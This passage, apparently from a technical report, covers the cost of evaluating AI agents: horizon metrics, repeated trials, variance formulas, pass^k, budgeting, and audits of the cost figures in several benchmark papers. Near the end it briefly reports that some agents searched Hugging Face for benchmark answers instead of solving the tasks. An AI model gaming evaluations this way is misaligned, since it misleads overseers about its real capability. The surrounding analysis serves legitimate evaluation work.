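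The two analyses differ mainly because of how Ord calculates the cost at a given horizon. A model's overall horizon rises when the model solves more long tasks, including tasks much longer than the horizon. Raising GPT-5's spending limit above $10 per task helped mostly with tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours, so Ord's method in effect divides the cost of a task of 4 hours or more by a horizon of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful rollouts on tasks of 1 to 2 hours had a median cost of $1.29. According to the reply, Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

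The reply has the stronger case on the trend because it covers more models and uses the costs of actual rollouts. Its 3% figure is less useful for budgeting because it counts only successes, and agents may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. An evaluator pays for failures too, and those of o1-preview, o1 and o3 were expensive. The figure is also a median, while budgeting requires the mean. METR's data combines input and output tokens, so the reply's estimates assume an equal split, which is unusual for agents. The estimates did roughly match the exact costs available for a few tasks.

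Even if the reply is right, testing frontier agents becomes more expensive as their horizons grow. At 3% of a $120 hourly wage, an agent costs $3.60 for each hour the task would take a person. Each rollout would cost $7.20 on a two-hour task and $144 on a 40-hour task. Running a benchmark of 100 tasks once would cost $720 at the shorter length and $14,400 at the longer one, although the agent would be just as cheap relative to a person. If Ord is right that hourly costs are also rising, the increase would be larger.

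### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon doesn't specify how much the agent or the person can spend on computing, and that spending matters a great deal in AI research. In July, METR (2026) proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, for tasks where the aim is to improve a score as much as possible. It is the total budget for labour, tokens and experiments at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better use of money until spending reaches that amount, after which the person is.

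METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and used a language model to estimate how much work had gone into past improvements. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

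Six agent rollouts then started from a recent record of about 86 seconds. Each had a limit of $10,000, according to The Decoder's news report *METR introduces a new metric*, so all six could cost up to $60,000 for a single problem. Each agent had constant access to four machines with H100 GPUs, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most rollouts. METR thinks a more efficient scaffold could cost much less.

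The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. METR repeated the measurements for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found that their apparent gains were random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 improved training speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At $2,500 for each 1%, people would have achieved Opus 4.8's gain for about $3,750, so the agent cost more than twice as much as people if it used its full $10,000.

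METR compares this pattern to picking apples. An agent may quickly collect the fruit it can reach, but spending more money or sending a second copy won't help it reach the higher branches. This is why an agent can beat a person on a $1,000 budget and lose on a $10,000 one. It also means that the cost of a short rollout is a poor guide to the cost of the next improvement.

The dollar figures are rough because they depend on two interviews and an assumed wage. METR argues that the comparison between models should be more reliable, since an error in the human cost affects all of them. The results are also out of date. As The Decoder points out, METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and models have improved since. If agents become cheaper than people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will stop being a usable measure.

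### Why fixed tests get cheaper and frontier tests don't

This seems to conflict with the rapid fall in AI prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was far faster than the average.

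Epoch's estimate keeps the test and the score fixed but lets the model change. When a new, cheaper model matches last year's best score, the evaluator can switch to it. A run that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year if the price continued to fall at the average rate.

Someone testing a new frontier model can't make that switch, because they need to measure that particular model at whatever price its developer charges. The old test may also have become too easy to be informative. If the best models already solve nearly all the tasks, the evaluator needs longer ones, which take more steps and tokens.

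Suppose the evaluator lengthens the tasks as fast as METR's time horizon grows, about tenfold a year. If the agent's cost per hour of human work stays the same, as the reply to Ord found, the $1,000 run will cost about $10,000 in a year. To keep the run at $1,000, the hourly cost of the newest models would have to fall by 90% a year. Epoch's 13-fold decline is more than that, but it applies to the cheapest model that can reach an old score, not to the newest models.

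GPU budgets have increased even more. The smallest budget for one attempt in the OpenRSI Index preview is about 120 times the most that a standard RE-Bench attempt used in 2024. Lower token prices don't reduce GPU costs.

Falling prices help evaluators who run the same test regularly, for example to check whether an update has made a product worse. They also make it affordable to repeat last year's frontier tests on this year's cheap models. But evaluators who have to assess a new model before its release can't wait a year for the price to fall.

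## What repeated trials add to the bill

Most published cost figures cover one trial per task. Running every task eight times costs about eight times as much, because each extra trial needs its own tokens, machine time and grading. Evaluators pay for repeats because an agent can solve a task on one trial and fail it on the next.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in the first of three runs and 0.10 in the last, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 in the first two and 0.70 in the last. A single run of each could have made either model look far better. Results also vary on research tasks. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), success on one problem depended on finding a different way to state the training objective, and Claude Opus 4.6 found it in only two of four runs.

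Small differences between rollouts can grow over a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated rollouts on SWE-bench Verified and found that they usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two rollouts were identical for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

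Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Even at a temperature of zero, rollouts diverge because servers round numbers and group requests differently each time. Setting it to zero can also lower the score. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### Two sources of error

A score can also mislead because of the tasks in the benchmark. Another 50 tasks of the same kind might have been easier. The formula for the variance of a mean score includes both sources of error:

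> **Variance of the mean score = (between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ k) ÷ N**

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *k* is the number of trials per task. Between-task variance measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another. Within-task variance measures how much the result changes when the agent repeats the same task, averaged over all tasks. A task the agent solves half the time adds 0.25 to that average, and a task it always or never solves adds 0. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

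Suppose an agent scores 60% on 50 tasks, with a between-task variance of 0.14 and a within-task variance of 0.10. With one trial per task, the standard error is √(0.24 ÷ 50), or 6.9 percentage points. Running eight trials per task costs eight times as much but reduces the standard error only to 5.5 points. Even unlimited trials would leave a standard error of 5.3 points, because repeating the same tasks gives no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

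Repeats help much more when two agents attempt the same tasks. If every task is equally hard for both, task difficulty cancels out and only the within-task variance remains. The standard error of the difference is then 6.3 points with one trial per task and 2.2 with eight. A difference needs to be about twice its standard error to be convincing, so the smallest convincing gap is about 12 points with one trial and about 4 with eight.

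The table compares standard errors, in percentage points, for eight trials on each of 50 tasks and one trial on each of 400 tasks. Both take 400 rollouts.

| What the evaluator wants to know | 50 tasks, 1 trial | 50 tasks, 8 trials | 400 tasks, 1 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's score on tasks of this kind | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| One agent's score on these exact tasks | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Difference between two agents on the same tasks | 6.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
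| Difference between two agents on different tasks | 9.8 | 7.8 | 3.5 |

An evaluator who wants to know how good an agent is at a kind of work should spend money on more tasks. Someone choosing between two agents can repeat existing tasks, which is usually cheaper than writing new ones. Auditors spent just over 1,100 hours preparing and reviewing 90 tasks for *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), or about 12 hours per task. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, each task would cost over $1,200, while one rollout with the most expensive agent cost $6.49. However, new tasks can be used to test every later model, so their cost is easier to justify for a benchmark that many people will use.

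*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool. Many benchmarks don't meet this assumption because their developers chose the tasks deliberately or took several from the same project. If the tasks don't represent the work of interest, running more trials won't correct that.

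Task difficulty also rarely cancels out completely. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how large the gap between two models' scores on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval must be to be statistically significant. The gap must be 11 points if the scores are treated as two separate tests. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

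Wang also compared two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified as their training progressed. The error left over from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from chance. In such a case, averaging 36 trials would cut the total error by about three-quarters. Very different agents find different tasks hard, so comparing them leaves more task error, and extra trials stop helping sooner.

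### How much scores vary in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation directly by running 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, close to the 0.10 in the example. With only 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points.

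From these results, they calculated how many runs an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The last column applies a hypothetical price of $1 per rollout.

| Real difference | Runs per agent | Rollouts for two agents | Cost at $1 per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 points | 2 | 2,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 | $9,000 |
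| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 | $36,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large costs roughly four times as much. A two-point gain from one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, even on a benchmark this large. The calculation accounts only for random variation in results on those 500 tasks, so detecting an improvement on coding tasks in general would be harder.

An agent's average score can stay steady across runs while many of its results on individual tasks change. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported most of its results from single runs because of the expense, but repeated its main configuration six times. The score averaged 17.9% with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index, although half of the 32 test cases passed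 in some runs and failed in others.

Rankings can be steady too if the agents are far enough apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, ran eight agents three times each. The top agent's score ranged from 32.7% to 40.2%, but first, second and last place never changed, though the agents in third and fourth swapped. Someone who needed only the winner could have paid for one run, but choosing between the middle agents would have taken more than three.

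Some agents get the same result on most tasks in every trial. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 desktop tasks five times and got the same score every time on 48. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results.

Running each task twice and adding trials only where the two results differ can save money, but it would miss many unstable tasks, because an agent that solves a task half the time will get two matching results half the time. It can also bias the score. If the evaluator adds six trials after a mixed pair, a task with a 20% chance of success would score about 13% on average.

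### Success on every trial

A company that wants an agent to issue refunds without human review needs to know how consistently the agent succeeds, and an average score is a poor guide to that. Pass^k measures consistency as the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance of at least one success in *k* trials.

One trial per task can't measure pass^k. Suppose one agent always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task. With one trial per task, both have an expected score of 60%, but pass^8 is 60% for the first agent and 1.7% for the second.

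If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes:

> **Pass^k for one task = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. If eight of ten trials succeed, the estimate of pass^2 is C(8, 2) ÷ C(10, 2) = 28 ÷ 45, or 62%. The evaluator needs at least *k* trials of every task, and more than *k* for a less noisy estimate.

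The best-known result comes from tau-bench, the 2024 customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. As *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single trials on its retail tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25%. (That paper prints the second figure as "pass@8", which can't be right, because the chance of at least one success can't be lower than the chance of success on one trial.)

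Newer agents do better, but many still score much lower over repeated trials. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that its own 32-billion-parameter model fell from 81.6% to 56.1% over four trials on the successor benchmark, tau²-bench. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Scores in the table can be compared only within the same benchmark and for the same number of trials.

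| Source and benchmark | Agent or model | Trials that must succeed | Average score | Success on all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond pass@1*: tau-bench retail | GPT-4o | 8 | 61% | 25% |
| *LOGIGEN*: tau²-bench retail | LOGIGEN-32B | 4 | 81.6% | 56.1% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified | Devstral-2, nano-agent | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| Huang and colleagues: FinancialAuditBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69.2% | 44.4% |
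| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 65.8% | 31.1% |
| Li and colleagues: Thinkingbox-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 45.6% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average score on Thinkingbox-Bench, but Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 trials and Kimi-K3 passed only 68. The table uses these counts. Li and colleagues give higher pass^20 figures, 46.9% and 17.6%, because they raise each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes counts as 36% instead of zero.

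Repeated trials also reduce uncertainty more for Kimi-K3 than for Astra. The published standard errors imply a within-task variance of about 0.13 for Kimi-K3 and 0.04 for Astra. Going from one trial to 20 therefore reduces the standard error of Kimi-K3's average from 2.2 points to 1.6, but Astra's only from 2.2 to 2.0. For Astra, the extra trials are worth paying for mainly to measure consistency.

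On *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of dependent software requests, the strongest models lost 1.8 to 3.8 points when all five trials had to succeed, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3. Nearly all 19 models could solve most tasks at least once, so the ranking depended mostly on how consistently they solved them.

Infrastructure faults can badly distort pass^k. Li and colleagues count API and other system errors as failed trials. If 1% of trials fail this way, a perfect agent would pass all 20 trials on only 82% of tasks. An evaluator who plans many trials therefore needs a more reliable set-up or has to replace the trials that hit these errors.

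*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), also from the group behind HAL, tested the consistency of 15 models on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 tau-bench tasks, running each task five times. It left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench because earlier work had found errors in them.

Their measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of trials that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five trials succeed or all five fail, but only 0.36 if four succeed. Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often no better than smaller ones. Their overall reliability score also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, it improved moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Token use and cost also varied a lot between trials of the same GAIA task, so a single trial gives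 a poor estimate of cost as well as accuracy.

The study's five repeats alone took 14,325 rollouts across the 15 models. The researchers also tested five rewordings of each task, simulated faults and changes to the tools. If each of those conditions took one rollout per task, the total was about 34,000 rollouts, compared with 21,730 for the original HAL study. At HAL's average of $1.84 per rollout, those 34,000 would cost about $63,000.

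### What evaluators run and pay

The number of trials varies widely between current benchmarks. Three to five is common, but some of the most expensive benchmarks still use one.

| Benchmark | Tasks × trials | Rollouts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| HAL, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 × 1 | 50 |
| Infrathon | 25 × 1 | 25 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 × 3 | 210 |
| CUA-Recovery, clean start | 184 × 3 | 552 |
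| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 × 5 | 445 |
| APIFlow-Bench | 467 × 5 | 2,335 |
| FinancialAuditBench | 45 × 8 | 360 |
| Thinkingbox-Bench | 507 × 20 | 10,140 |

Huang and colleagues publish the average cost of a rollout for each of their 11 models, so we can calculate how much the repeats on FinancialAuditBench added. One run of the 45 tasks would cost about $149 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $292 with Claude Fable 5.1, while eight runs would cost about $1,190 and $2,340. For all 11 models, the total rises from about $930 for one run to $7,470 for eight. The repeats showed that Opus 5.5 passed 20 tasks in all eight runs and Fable 5.1 only 14, a wider gap than their average scores suggest. But each task has only one group of eight trials, so the six-task difference is still uncertain.

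Running a benchmark 20 times uses a very large number of tokens, even when the tasks are fairly short. Li and colleagues' published averages imply about 200 million tokens for one Thinkingbox-Bench run with Claude Opus 5 and about 4 billion for all 20.

Hugging Face estimates that eight trials would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight trials of one agent on PaperBench would cost more than $75,000, up from about $9,500 for a single trial. For MLE-bench, Hugging Face estimates $5,500 for a single run and almost $100,000 to test six models three times each. Running all six models on Infrathon eight times would cost about $228,000 in GPU time at $2.50 an hour.

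These estimates assume that the evaluator repeats everything, which is rarely necessary. A cheaper plan is to run every agent once and repeat only the leading ones. At the prices on Princeton University's leaderboard, one run of the top three agents on each of HAL's nine benchmarks costs about $8,500, and eight runs cost about $68,000. Adding the $40,000 for the first run of every agent brings the total to about $108,000, roughly a third of the $320,000 for repeating everything. The evaluator should report the new trials separately from the first run, because agents that lead after a single run have often been lucky. This plan could also miss a good agent that was unlucky the first time.

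Paying for repeated trials doesn't guarantee that the published score measures consistency. In CUA-Recovery, Hu and colleagues ran every evaluation three times but counted a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt would score about 78% by that measure, but about 6% if all three attempts had to succeed. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tasks, reports both measures and the average, and many models score two to three times as high when only one attempt has to succeed. All three numbers come from the same attempts, so reporting them all doesn't require paying for more trials.

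## Estimating a bill in advance and checking a published one

An evaluator can use the cost identity to estimate a bill before paying for the full evaluation, or to check whether a published figure is believable. In both cases, the hardest part is working out the average cost of a rollout.

### Planning the comparison and running a pilot

The first step, before the pilot, is to settle the models, scaffold, effort setting, number of trials and prompts, including the wording of the tasks. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, varying the task descriptions and the reasoning effort. Going from low to maximum effort raised the typical cost of a rollout from 12 cents to 56 cents. Cutting a detailed task description down to a short summary raised the cost by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task.

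The pilot runs every model on a few tasks of different lengths. Human estimates of difficulty are only a rough guide to which tasks will be expensive. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Of the tasks that experts expected to take more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task they expected to take under 15 minutes. It's safer to pick several tasks at random from each length group than to rely on one "typical" task.

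The pilot also needs some tasks that the agents will probably fail. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on tasks that all eight models failed than on tasks that all eight solved. For GPT-5 the difference was under half a million. A model's estimate of its own token use is a poor substitute for a pilot, since every model that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated how many tokens it would use.

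Even a very small pilot improves a cost estimate. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from other tasks alone, the typical error was 161%. One trial rollout, costing 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten cut it to 25%. With one trial rollout, an evaluator would still have to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the true cost in 90% of cases. These results come from one model and five fairly short tasks. A whole benchmark probably needs a smaller margin because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out, but a wrong token price or effort setting skews every task's estimate in the same direction.

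### Recording every kind of token

For each pilot rollout, the evaluator should record new input, cache reads, cache writes and output separately, because a single token total can be calculated in several ways. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up programs, describes three. The hypothetical $0.75 rollout from earlier had 100,000 tokens of new input, a million of cached input and 20,000 of output. Its total is 1.12 million tokens if everything is counted in full, 120,000 if cached input is ignored, and 220,000 if cached input is counted at a tenth. The paper calls this last figure the "billed" total.

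*Transect* (2026), a tool for examining long agent evaluations, leaves cache reads out of its "billable" total, so that total would be 120,000 tokens for the same rollout. Neither total is proportional to the bill, because both weight output tokens and new input tokens equally.

Logs can also be incomplete. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on scientific problems, lacked full output counts for some models and estimated them from the length of the agents' text, at four characters per token. An error in a small token category can have a large effect on the estimated cost. In Smékal's experiment, output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost.

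### A worked budget

Suppose an evaluator wants to test three models on 100 tasks, with five trials per task. In the pilot, the average rollout costs $6.60 for the agent's tokens, $0.25 for the sandbox and $0.95 for grading, or $7.80 in total. The evaluator adds 15% for reruns.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 100 tasks × 5 trials × 3 models | 1,500 |
| Cost before reruns | 1,500 × $7.80 | $11,700 |
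| Reruns | 15% of $11,700 | $1,755 |
| **Total** | | **$13,455** |

The 15% covers a failure rate of about 13% if failed rollouts cost as much as complete ones. The $7.80 is an average across the three models, which might cost $15.00, $6.00 and $2.40 per rollout. In that case, dropping the most expensive model would cut the budget by almost two-thirds.

The estimate of about $13,500 assumes that the pilot captured the full range of costs. If 2% of rollouts run much longer than the rest and cost $150 each, those 30 rollouts add more than $4,000 before reruns.

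| Very long rollouts | Average rollout | Total with reruns |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.80 | $13,455 |
| 2% at $150 | $10.64 | $18,361 |
| 5% at $150 | $14.91 | $25,720 |
| 2%, stopped at $40 | $8.44 | $14,566 |

A pilot can easily miss very long rollouts. If they make up 2% of all rollouts, a pilot of 20 has a 67% chance of containing none, and a pilot of 60 still has a 30% chance. A pilot can also overestimate how common they are. If three of the 60 happen to be very long, the estimated rate is 5% and the estimated budget is almost $26,000.

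A sensible plan here is to expect $13,500, keep another $5,000 in reserve, and recalculate after the first few hundred rollouts. The evaluator should run these rollouts in random order, because the early average will be too low if all the short tasks come first.

### Spending limits and the invoice

A limit of $40 per rollout would keep the total before reruns below about $60,000 even if every rollout reached it. But the limit also affects the results, because some of the stopped rollouts might have succeeded, and $40 buys many more steps from a cheap model than from an expensive one. The evaluator should set the limit before seeing any scores and report how many rollouts reached it.

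Spending limits are rarely exact. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing scaffolds, explains that a scaffold can overspend while tools are running if it checks its budget only after a model's reply. Spending can exceed an overall limit by even more when many rollouts run in parallel, since each may have a call in progress when the money runs out.

After the evaluation, the evaluator should compare the scaffold's records with the provider's invoice. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists several likely causes of a mismatch. The scaffold may leave out failed calls that the provider charged for, or treat a model with an unknown price as free. It may also miss background calls, such as those that manage the agent's memory. Saving the invoice with the logs lets the next evaluator base an estimate on an actual cost.

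### Checking Risky-Bench

A published cost should match the token counts and prices behind it. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers could make agents behave unsafely while ordering food, arranging local services or booking travel. It estimates that each of seven models used 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens, and that the whole project cost about $1,500.

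| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Stated cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | $250 | $200 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $400 | $875 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $500 | $1,050 |
| Qwen-Plus | $0.40 | $1.20 | $100 | $100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.28 | $0.42 | $50 | $49 |
| Kimi-K2 | $0.14 | $2.30 | $150 | $129 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | $0.11 | $0.29 | $50 | $26 |
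| **Total** | | | **$1,500** | **$2,429** |

The stated costs add up correctly, but several don't match the prices beside them. Rounding could explain the small differences, but not the ones for GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Caching can't explain those either, because the output alone would cost $700 and $750, more than the stated costs. A half-price batch discount would bring the two models' totals to about $438 and $525, close to the stated costs, but agents can rarely use batch processing.

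Some of the prices may be wrong too. Claude Haiku 4.5 is listed at $3 and $15, which are the prices another 2026 paper, *Every Eval Ever*, uses for Claude Sonnet, a larger model.

The token counts are also doubtful. Zheng and colleagues describe about 1,000 rollouts per model with an average of 20 turns, which implies 2,500 output tokens per turn. If the scaffold sent all earlier output back with each call, the agent would reread 475,000 tokens per rollout, but the estimate allows for only 100,000 input tokens. The input and output counts can both be right only if the scaffold removed most of the output, such as the model's reasoning, before the next call.

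The cost table has no separate entry for the GPT-4.1 model that played the user or the one that graded the results, and it leaves out about 45 hours of human checking. The $1,500 is therefore best treated as a rough and probably low estimate of the agents' token cost.

### Checking SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) checks whether agents write code that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones, using 30 programming tasks that range from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The paper reports a total API cost of $38,904, but the rows in its table don't add up to that.

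| Agent | Runs | Hours | API cost | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 596 | 873 | $30,192 | $50.66 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 516 | 754 | $1,655 | $3.21 |
| OpenCode, various models | 800 | 929 | $1,611 | $2.01 |
| **Sum of rows** | **1,912** | **2,556** | **$33,458** | **$17.50** |
| **Stated total** | **2,046** | **2,739** | **$38,904** | **$19.01** |
| **Unexplained** | **134** | **183** | **$5,446** | **$40.64** |

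The table's runs, hours and dollars all add up to less than the reported totals, which suggests that the table omits a group of runs. The missing runs would cost about $41 each, which is closer to the cost of a Codex run than to that of the other agents' runs.

Higher per-token pricing can't explain why Codex cost almost 16 times as much per run as Claude Code, though the paper gives "higher per-token pricing" as the reason. *TraceBench* (2026), another agent benchmark, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If both agents used the same number of tokens of each kind, Codex's model would have to cost about $79 and $395 to produce that gap. OpenAI's older GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10 in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), and *TraceBench* lists the newer GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30.

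Codex's higher cost may be more likely to come from an accounting difference than from far greater token use. The average run took about an hour and a half with either agent, and Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, a closely related model, used relatively few tokens on coding tasks. If Codex's cached input was charged at full price, for example, its input cost could be up to ten times too high, assuming the usual cached price of a tenth of the full rate. The Claude Code figure could also be too low if its logs left out some calls. Without token counts for each agent, we can't tell which explanation is right, so neither per-run cost is a safe basis for a budget.

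The paper also describes its total time as "GPU-equivalent hours", although the researchers accessed all the models through APIs. A reader who took this to mean rented GPU time would add about $6,800 at $2.50 an hour, double-counting a cost that the API charges already include.

### The $46,000 figure for HAL

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected results from HAL's public leaderboard and added up the costs listed there, which came to $46,000. This is more than HAL's original $40,000 because the leaderboard had gained more runs in the meantime. Hugging Face describes the $46,000 as the cost of an "independent reproduction" of HAL, but Ndzomga did not rerun the benchmark, so the two teams did not spend a combined $86,000.

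The two totals agree because they mostly count the same runs, so the second doesn't confirm the first. Ndzomga is a HAL author, but an outsider who added up the same leaderboard would not have reproduced the experiment either. Readers can detect this kind of double counting by checking whether a paper describes new rollouts or only new analysis.

### What a cost report should state

Each of these problems would be easier to resolve with a fuller cost report. The most useful details are:

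| Detail | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider, scaffold and effort setting | Repeat the same set-up |
| Tasks, trials, and rollouts started, completed and discarded | Work out what "one run" means and what failures cost |
| New input, cache reads, cache writes and output | Recalculate the cost at other prices |
| The price of each kind of token, with the date | Check the arithmetic |
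| Mean, median and highest cost per rollout, and the number that reached a limit | Allow for very long rollouts |
| Sandbox time, GPU-hours, grading and human work | Add the costs outside the agent's token bill |
| Whether the total is an invoice, a list-price calculation or an estimate | Judge how exact it is |

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial records, comes close to this standard for token costs. It gives four prices for almost every model and the average use of each kind of token. For Claude Opus 5.5, these work out to $1.55 per attempt, close to the $1.56 the paper reports. Cache writes make up nearly half of that, so a report that left them out would give a much lower figure. The paper also discloses that one attempt with Kimi recorded no tokens and counts as zero in its averages.

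Even complete reports may not be comparable. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that review medical records, warns that scaffolds count steps differently and that some services don't report cache reads. It recommends stating the source of each figure and comparing costs only among agents whose usage data researchers obtain in the same way.

### What shared logs could save

A cost report lets other people check a bill, and full logs can save them from paying to rerun the benchmark. Ndzomga's study, for example, used results from runs that would have cost $46,000 to repeat.

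Ndzomga also found that later evaluations can be made cheaper by running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, and largely preserved the ranking of agents. With a typical reduction of 58%, the $13,455 budget above would fall to about $5,650 if the remaining tasks cost as much on average as the removed ones. The method needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents. It also predicts rankings much better than scores, so it doesn't suit an evaluator who needs to know how capable one agent is. The study was possible because HAL and Terminal-Bench published results for each task, which Ndzomga notes most benchmarks don't do.

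The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, is trying to make such reuse routine. It says it launched Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for evaluation results, in February 2026. The paper *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record describes one evaluation, and an optional file can hold the result of every task, including an agent's messages and tool calls.

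The format can store token counts, including cached and reasoning tokens, but doesn't require them. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that cost is underreported and hard to work out from the records. About 98% of the results don't identify the service that ran the model, so it is hard to find the right price even for results that include token counts.

Repeating the roughly 230,000 stored results would cost an estimated $4,000 to $370,000. The low figure is for a very cheap model with no judge, and the high one is for an expensive model with 60% more tokens for grading. Both assume 1,000 questions per evaluation and only 120 tokens per question. HELM, the 2022 evaluation of language models, averaged about 700 tokens per query, so the real cost could be several times higher. The estimate also leaves out the extra cost of agent evaluations, repeated trials and failed attempts.

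This is the cost of replacing the database, not the amount it saves. A stored result saves money only if someone would otherwise have paid to run the same evaluation, and nobody would rerun all 230,000. Hugging Face argues that reusing each expensive evaluation just once would save more than all methods of shrinking benchmarks combined, but gives no measurements to support this.

Old logs can provide the comparison results, which are often a large part of the bill, but evaluating a new model or scaffold still requires new rollouts. If two of the three models in the worked budget already had suitable public logs, the evaluator would pay only for the third. At the example prices, that would cost $1,380 to $8,625, depending on which model it was.

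Publishing everything is also risky because a later agent could copy a solution from a public log, and the evaluator would then have to pay for new tasks. HAL reports that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

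## Which organisations can afford frontier agent evaluation

Almost anyone can pay to run one agent on one cheap benchmark. Testing every new frontier model several times costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That is a small expense for an AI company or a large government institute, but few university groups could afford it.

The table shows the cost of five levels of testing. The last is hypothetical and assumes 12 new models a year, each tested eight times on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at HAL's average cost per model. Each model also attempts Terminal-Bench-Science three times, assuming the same cost as Claude Fable 5's entry.

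| Level of testing | Example | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|
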